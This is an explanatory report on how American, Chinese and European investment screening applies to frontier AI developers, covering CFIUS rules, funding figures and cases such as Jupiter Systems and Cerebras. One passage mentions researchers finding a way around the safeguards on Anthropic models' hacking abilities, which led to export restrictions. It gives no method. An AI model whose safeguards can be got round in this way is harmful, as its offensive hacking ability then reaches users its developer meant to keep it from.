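# Investment screening and who builds frontier AI

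## What investment screening is and how frontier AI is paid for

Investment screening is government review of cross-border investments, with power to approve them, attach conditions, block them or undo them. Inbound screening covers foreign investment in a country's own companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury chairs, does this for the American government. Outbound screening, which is much newer, covers investment by a country's own people and companies in businesses abroad. The Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program, which bans some American investments in Chinese technology companies and requires notice of others, took effect in January 2025. China reviews investment in both directions. In the European Union, member states review inbound investment under a common framework.

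These powers now reach frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They need very large sums of money, and some of it comes from abroad. A government that can refuse an investment, or set terms for it, may therefore have some influence over who builds the most capable systems and how. The strength of that influence depends partly on what an investor gets in return for its money.

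### What an investor gets

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company. It entitles the holder to a portion of any profit the company pays out, and of the price if someone buys the whole company. Voting rights let shareholders elect directors and approve or reject major decisions such as mergers. The directors form the board, which hires and fires the chief executive and sees confidential papers that ordinary shareholders do not, so large investors often negotiate for the right to appoint a director. Information rights are contractual rights to receive regular accounts, inspect the books and sometimes send an observer to board meetings. Control is the power to decide a company's important matters, by whatever means. It does not require a majority of the shares, and an investor with a fifth of them and a veto over the budget may have it.

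Companies can grant these rights separately. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed beforehand with the American securities regulator, describes five classes of stock. Class A, which was sold to the public, carries a claim on profits and one vote per share. Class N, held mostly by business partners, carries the same claim but no vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders organized, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most questions but no claim on profits. Class T lets a trust of outsiders with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of the directors, and Class E gives employees a vote on a few matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's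 warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

A government has a different reason to care about each right. A foreign state's claim on profits is probably the least worrying, since dividends alone give it no control over the company. Votes and board seats are more serious because their holder could press a developer to open a laboratory in a particular country, sell to its armed forces, or release a model sooner than the staff think wise. Access to information may matter most in AI, because a director or observer could learn how the company trains its models or where its security is weak, and pass that on without any record in the share register.

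The worry about outbound investment is that the money, and the useful knowledge that goes with it, will help a rival. The Treasury has said that its outbound program concentrates on investments that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Intangible benefits include management advice, introductions to customers and help with recruiting. Investors who buy shares on a stock exchange usually provide none of these, and the program exempts publicly traded securities. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless asks whether such passive investment could contribute to Chinese technology with military uses.

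Influence can also come from commercial contracts. Lichtenberg (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the two companies together own 28 percent of Anthropic, all of it non-voting. They also rent Anthropic its computing power and resell its models. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it warns in the prospectus that the cloud companies may gain insight into its operations. Both companies are American, so inbound screening does not apply to them. But a foreign supplier with similar contracts would have much of the leverage of a large shareholder, even though an ordinary supply contract is not an investment.

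### Screening and the laws beside it

People often confuse investment screening with export controls, sanctions and merger control, which are related but separate bodies of law. Suppose a Californian company called Larkspur trains frontier models. The table shows five things it might do and the American law that would apply to each.

| What Larkspur does | Law that applies | What decides the matter |
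| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells a tenth of its shares and a board seat to an Abu Dhabi fund | Inbound screening | Whether this investor, with these rights, endangers national security |
| Buys a fifth of a Shanghai start-up that trains large models | Outbound screening | Whether the start-up's technology puts the deal in the banned or the notifiable class |
| Ships advanced AI chips to a data center in Shenzhen | Export controls | Whether this item may go to this destination and this user |
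| Sells subscriptions to a company on a Treasury blacklist | Sanctions | Whether the customer's name is on the list |
| Merges with an American rival | Merger control | Whether the merger would harm competition, whatever the owners' nationality |

Ownership changes hands in the first, second and last cases. Export controls apply to items and technical knowledge, and sanctions apply to named people or organizations, so both can apply without any investment. One transaction can also fall under several laws. If the Abu Dhabi fund wanted Larkspur to ship chips to the Gulf as part of the deal, CFIUS would review the share sale and the chips would need to satisfy the export rules.

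CFIUS reviews individual deals, but the outbound program has no case-by-case review, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so Larkspur would have to work out for itself whether its Shanghai purchase was illegal, notifiable or neither. Members of Congress proposed a "reverse CFIUS" that would examine outbound deals one at a time, and another bill took an approach closer to sanctions by restricting particular entities. The law that Congress passed in December 2025, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), keeps the bans and notices and adds a power to impose sanctions on certain Chinese-linked companies.

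China separates these categories less clearly. Its outbound investment regulations, which took effect in July 2026, also restrict transfers of technology, including indirect ones such as sending engineers abroad or giving remote technical support, according to Caixin's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scruntinize Overseas Investment* (2026). Dai Menghao, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, told Caixin that American outbound rules exist mainly to stop American capital from building up a rival's strategic industries, while the Chinese rules exist mainly to keep China's technological advantages at home.

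Merger control is the regime most easily mistaken for investment screening in AI, because both can apply to the same shareholding. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' deals with AI developers. She was concerned about conflicts of interest among companies that are investors, suppliers and competitors at once. A foreign cloud company with the same stake in a developer would have faced that inquiry and possibly a CFIUS review as well.

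### What frontier AI costs and who pays

Most of the money goes on computing. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and was on track to spend about $9 billion in 2025.

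Commitments to future spending are far larger. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's September prospectus showed $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely cannot cancel. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) repeats a figure reported in July for OpenAI of more than $665 billion in chips and data centers. These obligations run over many years, so they aren't comparable to one year's costs, but they explain why companies with fast-growing sales keep going back to investors.

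Large technology companies have been the biggest source of money in private funding rounds. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, so these three companies supplied about nine-tenths of it. Many such investors are also suppliers and get some of their money back as payment for chips and cloud services. When Anthropic closed its public offering, it also sold $26 billion of non-voting stock privately, and every buyer was a chip or cloud company: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the support is debt, such as Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, which cover Anthropic's chip rent and accumulate interest at 9 percent (Rijo,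 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The next source of money is venture capital and other investment funds. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the $65 billion round that Anthropic (2026) raised in May at a valuation of $965 billion. State-owned investment funds, known as sovereign wealth funds, now take part in nearly every large round and sometimes lead one. GIC (2026), which invests for Singapore, and the fund manager Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February. Temasek, also of Singapore, and MGX, of Abu Dhabi, invested in Anthropic's May round and are among the backers that OpenAI (2026) listed for its March round.

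Public shareholders began investing on a large scale only in 2026. Anthropic's offering raised $93.5 billion before costs, of which the company received $91.6 billion and selling shareholders the rest. SpaceX, the rocket company that also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, had raised $75 billion on the stock market in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and has already raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. Including a further $11 billion that OpenAI reportedly raised in November, Anthropic and OpenAI secured about $345 billion in 2026, some of it still conditional.

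Chinese developers also raise money from private technology companies and stock markets, and the Chinese state invests through funds owned by the central government and individual cities. The state's share is harder to estimate. The sums overall are smaller than in the US. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI spends about ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The gap in ability is not tenfold, because a company at the frontier pays for many experiments to find out what works at scale, and a company some way behind can learn from the results and avoid much of the expense. Withholding money should therefore hurt a company trying to lead more than a competent follower.

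### How capital could work as a lever

Private investors already use money to steer developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A government that reviews investments hopes to do something similar with other people's money, which works only if three conditions hold, one after another.

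Officials can screen a deal only if the law covers it and they know about it. If the Abu Dhabi fund offers Larkspur $5 billion for non-voting shares with no access to confidential information, the law may not cover the purchase. Even if it does, officials may never hear of it. The fund might also avoid review by investing in Larkspur through an American-run fund.

The money also has to be hard to replace. If the government forbids the purchase and a pension fund in Toronto buys the same shares at the same price a week later, the only effect on Larkspur is a week's delay. The same is true when the government prefers a mitigation agreement, a binding set of conditions under which a risky investment may go ahead. Larkspur will accept expensive conditions only if finding another investor would cost it more. A developer in Anthropic's position has little to fear from losing any single backer.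 By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, before the public offering. A young company with six months' cash is much more vulnerable to losing an investor.

Finally, the loss or the conditions have to change what the developer does. Larkspur might respond to a $5 billion shortfall by training a smaller model, which would change its place at the frontier. It might equally cut its advertising, or drop safety research that brings in no revenue. Similarly, a condition that keeps the Abu Dhabi fund out of the laboratory protects Larkspur's secrets but may not change its training plans, testing or release dates.

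Failure at any one of these points is enough to remove the government's leverage. If a government had an even chance at each of the three, given success at the one before, it would get its way in one case out of eight. China's outbound controls fit the same pattern, except that the state often withholds the company itself, its staff and its technology, and the route out of the country is what must be hard to replace.

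### Chronology

The American entries from 2018 onward follow the Congressional Research Service, and the last entry follows Caixin.

- **1975:** President Gerald Ford creates CFIUS by executive order, chiefly to monitor foreign investment.
- **1988:** Congress passes the Exon-Florio amendment, which lets the president block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.
- **2007:** The Foreign Investment and National Security Act gives CFIUS a basis in statute.
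- **2018:** The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act strengthens CFIUS's powers over investments in critical technology, critical infrastructure and sensitive personal data.
- **2019:** The European Union adopts a common framework for its members' inbound screening.
- **January 2021:** China's current measures for security review of foreign investment take effect, with an office in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency.
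- **April 2021:** The British Parliament passes the National Security and Investment Act.
- **August 2023:** President Joe Biden orders the Treasury to set up an outbound program for semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.
- **January 2025:** The Outbound Investment Security Program comes into force.
- **December 2025:** Congress passes the COINS Act, which extends the program to more countries and technologies for seven years.
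- **March 2026:** The Trump administration is considering changes to the program under the new act, whose technical details Congress left to the Treasury.
- **July 2026:** China's regulations on outbound investment take effect, with a security review of overseas deals.

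## How the United States reviews foreign money in AI companies

CFIUS may consider only how a foreign investment would affect American national security. Its nine member agencies include the Departments of Defense, Justice and Commerce.

### Which deals fall under the law

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, in any industry. Since the 2018 reform, it can also review smaller stakes, but only in businesses that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and only if the investor gets certain rights beyond the shares themselves. Compute Law Blog lists the three rights that count under section 800.211 of the regulations: access to important unpublished technical information; a board seat as a director or observer, or the right to nominate a director; and involvement, other than through voting shares,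 in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data.

The law firm Carter Ledyard points out that the size of the stake does not matter. A foreign investor with 1 percent of a developer and a board observer seat is covered by the law, while one with 15 percent, no such rights and no other power over the company may well not be.

Frontier developers probably count as sensitive businesses on more than one ground. The data category covers businesses that maintain or collect sensitive personal data of American citizens (Latham & Watkins, 2025). A developer whose chatbot stores medical and financial questions from millions of people probably qualifies whatever the legal status of its technology, which matters more for whether the investor has to report the deal.

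Most investors can choose whether to file with CFIUS. Filing offers certainty, because once CFIUS clears a deal, the government normally cannot reopen it unless the parties misled officials or seriously violated their conditions. A deal that nobody reported stays open to review indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026).

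Cooley (2020), another law firm, describes two situations in which filing is compulsory. The first applies when a foreign investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. The second applies when an investor gains control of a business that develops a critical technology, or any of the three rights in that business, and the business would need an export license to send the technology to the investor or the investor's owners. The regulations exempt certain investors from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

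### Whether model weights are a critical technology

The CFIUS regulations take their definition of critical technologies from export control rules, and two parts of that definition matter for AI. The first covers goods and know-how that the Commerce Department restricts on its Commerce Control List for certain reasons, including regional stability. The second covers emerging and foundational technologies that the department controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4817).

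Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. In January 2025, the *AI Diffusion Rule* from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covers the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level that the largest current models exceed. Because the license requirement is in the part of the export regulations that deals with regional stability, a company that trains such a model and keeps its weights private develops a critical technology.

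Commerce has announced that it will rescind this rule but has not formally done so, although people often describe it as rescinded. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records that Jeffery Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to apply it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect on May 12, 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies to keep checking exports of covered weights against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

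For CFIUS, a developer with covered weights is probably still a critical-technology business, even if Commerce is not enforcing the license requirement. CFIUS's definition depends on whether an item is on Commerce's export control list and for what reason, and declining to enforce a license requirement does not take the item off the list. An investor could argue that an unenforced requirement does not count, but skipping the filing on that basis would risk a penalty, and the filing is only a short form.

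A second ground existed for 18 days in June 2026. Commerce ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the letter, including section 4817, the emerging-technology power that also appears in the CFIUS definition. An export-control expert cited by the Miami Herald said Commerce had never used that power before. On its face, the letter made the two models critical technologies in their own right. Commerce withdrew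 the license requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which presumably ended the second ground.

The letter was open to challenge. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive. But Commerce showed that it could change a developer's export status overnight with a private letter, and it could do so again after an investment is signed but before it closes.

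A developer might also qualify through technology other than its weights, such as advanced chips it designs itself. The compulsory-filing rule applies to a business that produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops the technology. Compute Law Blog seems to read this too broadly when it argues that operators of AI data centers often qualify because their chips and software are under export control, since a company that only runs chips it bought from Nvidia does none of these things.

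### From filing to decision

The parties can submit either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration, and it can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone, or open a review itself. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can then investigate for up to 45 more days, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the case to the president, the president has 15 days to decide. Under these limits, the longest route takes 120 days.

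The process can take longer in practice. If the parties need more time to agree on conditions, they can withdraw their notice with CFIUS's permission and file again, which restarts the clock. The clock also stops when Congress lets government funding lapse. Three lapses stopped it for more than 120 days in total for cases in the 2025 reporting period, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Wiley. The last shutdown ended on April 30, 2026, and Dechert, another law firm, warned clients to expect uneven delays while officials cleared the backlog. For a developer that has to buy computing capacity by a deadline, a delay of several months may be as damaging as an onerous condition.

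Before CFIUS imposes conditions or refers a case to the president, it has to assess threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is whether the investor's owners, government and record suggest that it could and would do harm. Vulnerability is what a hostile investor could exploit at the American company. Consequence is the damage to national security if that happened. At a frontier developer, the vulnerability might be model weights that an insider could copy, and the consequence might be that a foreign intelligence service gets its own unrestricted version of the model.

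The three parts don't carry equal weight in every case. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) argues that once CFIUS has found a compelling vulnerability, it rarely struggles to make a sufficient case that a Chinese investor poses a threat. If that is right, the threat assessment matters most for investors from other countries.

CFIUS clears most cases. Where a risk remains, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement or impose conditions. If it concludes that no conditions would be enough, the parties usually give up the deal, because otherwise CFIUS would refer it to the president, whose decision would be public. The president can prohibit a deal, or order the buyer to sell, if he or she finds credible evidence of a threat to national security and finds that other laws, not counting emergency economic powers, are inadequate to deal with it.

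### Three investors in one developer

Suppose that Larkspur, the Californian developer from the earlier examples, has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and keeps the weights to itself.

A Dutch pension fund wants to buy 2 percent of Larkspur's shares, with ordinary votes, no place on the board and no technical briefings. The fund would get neither control nor any of the three rights, so CFIUS has no jurisdiction and the fund has nothing to file. If the fund later makes a further investment that includes a private briefing on Larkspur's training methods, CFIUS could review that purchase, however small.

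An Abu Dhabi state fund wants 9 percent of Larkspur and a board observer. The observer alone brings the deal under the law. The compulsory-filing rule for foreign states does not apply, because the stake is below 25 percent. The rule for critical technologies probably does, because Larkspur would need a license to send its weights to the fund under the unenforced regulation of January 2025. Careful lawyers would file, and CFIUS might clear the deal but limit what the observer may see. If the fund gave up the observer, it would be in the same legal position as the pension fund, with a stake more than four times as large.

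The third investor is a Shanghai technology company that wants 60 percent. That stake would give it control, so CFIUS has jurisdiction whatever Larkspur makes, and the parties must file because sending the weights to China would require a license. Conditions are unlikely to save the deal, because keeping a majority owner away from the company's technology is much harder than restricting an outside investor's access. The parties would probably withdraw or never sign.

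### What a mitigation agreement can demand

In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS lists the kinds of measures it adopted that year. Several would suit an agreement covering the Abu Dhabi fund's investment in Larkspur. The agreement could require a security officer and a director whom the government has approved. It could confine the weights and training code to a separate network, open only to authorized staff, and require certain equipment and operations to stay in the United States. Larkspur might have to give notice before the fund's employees visit, restrict its communications with them, and pay for an independent audit. The fund might need official approval before increasing its stake or rights.

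CFIUS can impose stronger measures when a foreign investor has control. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, approved people exercise the investor's votes, so the investor keeps its financial interest but loses much of its influence over the company. CFIUS can also bar certain categories of people from particular jobs, or make the company promise to keep supplying the government for a set period.

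At least two agencies monitor each new agreement. They can inspect the premises, demand records and interview staff. If the company breaks the terms, they can recommend a penalty or a new review. None of the measures on CFIUS's list covers how a company tests its AI models or decides when to release them.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

The number of filings the committee dealt with rose to 347, which Clifford Chance (2026) describes as the first increase since 2022. All of the growth came from short declarations. The table's 2024 figures come from an earlier commentary by Wiley, *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, and its 2025 figures come from CFIUS.

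| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| All filings | 325 | 347 |
| Site visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |
| Civil penalties | 5 | None reported |

Of the 140 declarations, 51 were mandatory. CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It investigated 114 of the 207 full notices. The parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled in 51 of those cases, so there were fewer separate deals than notices. CFIUS cleared 15 notices, about 7 percent, with a mitigation agreement. Parties abandoned seven deals because CFIUS found no adequate conditions or because they rejected the ones it proposed, and the president prohibited two others. Those nine deals equal about 4 percent of notices. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) counts four presidential decisions across 2024 and 2025 and considers the risk of an extreme outcome greater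 than at any time since the 2018 reform.

Enforcement looks thinner. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and it made 40 site visits that year, or about one for every six. It formally found twice that parties had failed to make a required filing, but reported no fines. In its analysis of the annual report, Pillsbury attributes lower mitigation figures partly to the funding lapses and partly to the administration's wish to speed up investment.

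CFIUS also has to find deals that nobody reports. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases from tips, intelligence, press reports and commercial databases. It investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. Many of these cases were no doubt harmless or outside CFIUS's legal authority, but it examined so few closely that a small stake with an informal right to information could easily escape notice.

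CFIUS's published statistics don't show how often it has reviewed an AI developer, because they use standard industry codes, which have no category for AI. The law also requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. The nearest published category is critical technology, with 166 transactions in 2025. Japanese investors accounted for 20, and Chinese and Emirati investors for eight each. China was the largest source of full notices overall, according to Wiley's commentary on the 2025 report, so Chinese investors seem to file mostly about other kinds of business.

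### Jupiter Systems

One recent case is unusually public because it went to court. Jupiter Systems, of Hayward, California, makes equipment and software for control-room video walls. Its customers include the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Takes Unprecedented Action to Enforce CFIUS Divestment Order*. In 2020 the Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn without telling CFIUS. Officials identified the purchase only in March 2024 and requested a notice, according to the National Law Review's *Unsheathing its Sword* (2026).

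CFIUS found that a company on the American government's list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. It concluded that no conditions would remove the risk. On July 8, 2025, President Donald Trump prohibited the acquisition, five years after it closed, and gave Suirui 120 days to sell. The order also immediately cut off Suirui's access to Jupiter's private source code, computer systems and American premises, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). According to The Wire China, this was only the seventh time a president had used the power to unwind a deal.

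Suirui obtained two extensions, which gave it until February 3, 2026, but it still did not sell. Six days later the Justice Department sued to enforce the order. It was the first such suit under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which gives CFIUS its powers. Suirui and Jupiter replied that CFIUS had violated their right to due process by giving them only summaries of its evidence. They also argued that a risk the government had tolerated for years could not be urgent. Suirui said that it was trying to sell but needed approval from the Chinese government.

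On May 26 the district court sided with the government and put Jupiter under a receiver, an independent manager who answers to the court. It held that the companies could raise a constitutional defense, but that CFIUS's letters had probably given them enough notice and opportunity to respond. The court did not require proof that Suirui had misused its position. It reasoned that Suirui's control of Jupiter was itself the danger, and that monitoring or more time would leave that control in place. The ruling is preliminary, and Suirui has appealed.

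The receivership took control away from Suirui but did not produce a sale. Freshfields reports that in June the receiver projected that Jupiter would run out of cash by mid-July. The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* reports that in August the dispute was still unresolved and the company was close to bankruptcy. The case is good evidence that the government can act against an acquisition many years later and that a court will take a company away from an owner who delays. It is less reassuring as a model for AI. A court can transfer Jupiter's shares and offices, but a forced sale of a frontier developer would not recover weights and training methods that a foreign owner had copied during five years of ownership.

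### The America First policy and the fast track

In February 2025 the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum that calls for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and an easier path for investors from allied countries. To use that path, investors should "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", as quoted in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Under the memorandum, mitigation agreements should also consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date. That may suit a deal in which the company has to sell a building or move a database, but it is a poor fit for a foreign observer at an AI laboratory, because the risk lasts as long as the observer stays.

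The Known Investor Program is the fast track for trusted investors. The Treasury announced it in May 2025, launched a pilot that year and sought public comments until March 18, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Investors would give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they had a deal to file. To qualify, they would need a history of dealings with CFIUS, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries through their owners, managers, staff and suppliers, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*.

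The argument in favor is mostly about saving time. A sovereign wealth fund that invests in American companies several times a year answers many of the same questions in every filing, and officials check the same answers each time. If both did this work only once, the fund would have more certainty and CFIUS staff would have more time for difficult cases. Developers could also more easily accept money from allied countries when a funding round has to close quickly.

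Critics have reason to doubt how much CFIUS can learn from an investor's trusted status. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German-registered drug company that wanted to buy another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. An investor's ownership and partnerships can also change after it qualifies, so the vetting would need regular updates. And investors may find the benefit small for how much they have to disclose. Dechert cautions that membership would be neither a safe harbor nor advance clearance.

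The advance file has another limitation in AI deals. CFIUS can use it to settle much of the threat analysis, which concerns the investor, but vulnerability and consequence depend on the company receiving the money. An Abu Dhabi fund with an excellent record may need little further checking when it buys into a hotel chain. If the same fund wants an observer on Larkspur's board, CFIUS still has to find out what the observer could learn there and who else might obtain that information.

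## Foreign state and Chinese money in American frontier developers

CFIUS is not allowed to reveal which deals it has reviewed, so the public learns about foreign stakes in American AI companies from announcements, court papers, stock-market filings and leaks. These sources usually name the investor, but they often omit the size of its stake and rarely describe its rights.

### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

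FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had invested about $500 million in Anthropic. By early 2024 its bankruptcy estate held nearly 8 percent of the company in nonvoting shares and was selling them to repay FTX's customers. CNBC reported that March that Anthropic's executives had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, and that the founders had a right to challenge any buyer. They did not object to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi. A Mubadala company was the largest buyer in the estate's first sale, paying about $500 million of the $884 million total.

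Anthropic relied on its private rights over its own shares to refuse Saudi money. No CFIUS decision on the sale is public, and a non-voting minority stake with no access to technical information would normally fall outside the committee's powers. Anthropic gave up very little by refusing, because the proceeds were going to FTX's creditors. A developer that was short of cash and selling new shares would give up more.

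### Gulf funds in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that now invests in many large AI funding rounds, was set up in 2024 with Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 as founding partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also chairs G42 and is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so MGX is hard to treat as a purely financial investor.

MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and, two months later, a $6 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2026 it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round, which made it a backer of three direct rivals, as the business news service EnterpriseAM points out. Anthropic already had two Middle Eastern investors, since Mubadala had bought shares from FTX and the Qatar Investment Authority had joined a $13 billion round in 2025. EnterpriseAM overlooks Mubadala's purchase and describes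 the Qatari fund as Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern investor before MGX.

xAI has a wider range of Gulf investors. Its December 2024 round included the state funds of Qatar and Oman and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding. In February 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI. SpaceX had bought xAI on February 2, so Humain's stake became a holding in SpaceX. Anthropic had turned away the same kind of investor in 2024.

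An investor in three rivals could learn a lot if each gave it confidential accounts and briefings. OpenAI tried to limit this risk privately. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its new round not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. MGX went on to fund both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said in the litigation with Musk that investors with continuing access to confidential information would lose that access if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor. It is not public whether MGX ever had such access.

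Its voting rights are also unclear. They would matter little at Anthropic, where the founders' company and the trust together control nearly every vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its non-voting Class N stock generally converts to voting Class A stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A foreign fund that bought Class N shares from a cloud company would then get votes the seller did not have.

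### SoftBank and the Singaporean funds

The largest known foreign stake in an American frontier developer belongs to SoftBank, a private company from Japan, a U.S. ally. SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in 2024 and led a $40 billion round in 2025. When it committed another $30 billion in February 2026, it said its total investment would reach $64.6 billion and its stake about 13 percent.

SoftBank could cut OpenAI's 2025 round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganize its for-profit business by the end of that year. No Gulf fund is known to have obtained a condition like this. OpenAI completed the reorganization in October. It had its own reasons, and other investors wanted the change too, but the condition let a foreign investor tie billions of dollars to a developer's legal form without needing a majority or a veto.

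Japan is not one of the four countries whose investors can qualify for an exemption from CFIUS's filing rules, so SoftBank probably had to file if its minority stake in OpenAI came with any of the rights that bring such a stake under the law. Neither company has published a CFIUS decision on the stake.

GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's February 2026 round with Coatue and was one of six co-leaders of the May round, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. A co-leader of a round that large is probably a substantial shareholder, but the announcements don't include how much each investor paid.

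### Two reviews of chip companies

CFIUS is publicly known to have reviewed two foreign stakes, both in companies that design AI chips. The first was in Rain Neuromorphics, a Californian start-up that Altman had backed personally and whose chips imitate features of the brain. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in the start-up's $25 million round in 2022. The Biden administration made the fund sell its stake after a CFIUS review (Ronik, 2023, *U.S. Intervenes in Saudi-Backed AI Startup Deal Over Security*).

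The order became public through a press leak, and the government gave no reasons. Officials may have worried about Saudi Arabia's ties to China, about what a lead investor could learn about the company's designs, or about something in the fund's record. CFIUS was willing to undo a small investment in an early-stage company more than a year after the money arrived.

Cerebras, another Californian company, makes very large chips for training and running AI models. When it applied to list its shares in September 2024, it disclosed in its registration statement that G42 had supplied 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of that year and had agreed to buy $335 million of its stock. The two companies had notified CFIUS of the purchase. They then changed the agreement to give G42 only non-voting shares, argued that this put the deal outside the committee's jurisdiction, and asked to withdraw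 the notice.

The CFIUS review delayed Cerebras's listing. The company announced clearance at the end of March 2025, six months after it had applied to list. Giving up votes may have helped G42 keep its investment, but it did much less to reduce G42's influence, because a customer that provides seven-eighths of a company's revenue can make demands without voting shares.

### Chinese money in SpaceX before its listing

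No Chinese company is known to openly hold a large stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The best-documented Chinese money went into SpaceX, now xAI's owner, while SpaceX was still a private rocket company. Two Democratic senators, Warren and Kim (2026), collected the evidence in a letter to the defense secretary three days after SpaceX bought xAI.

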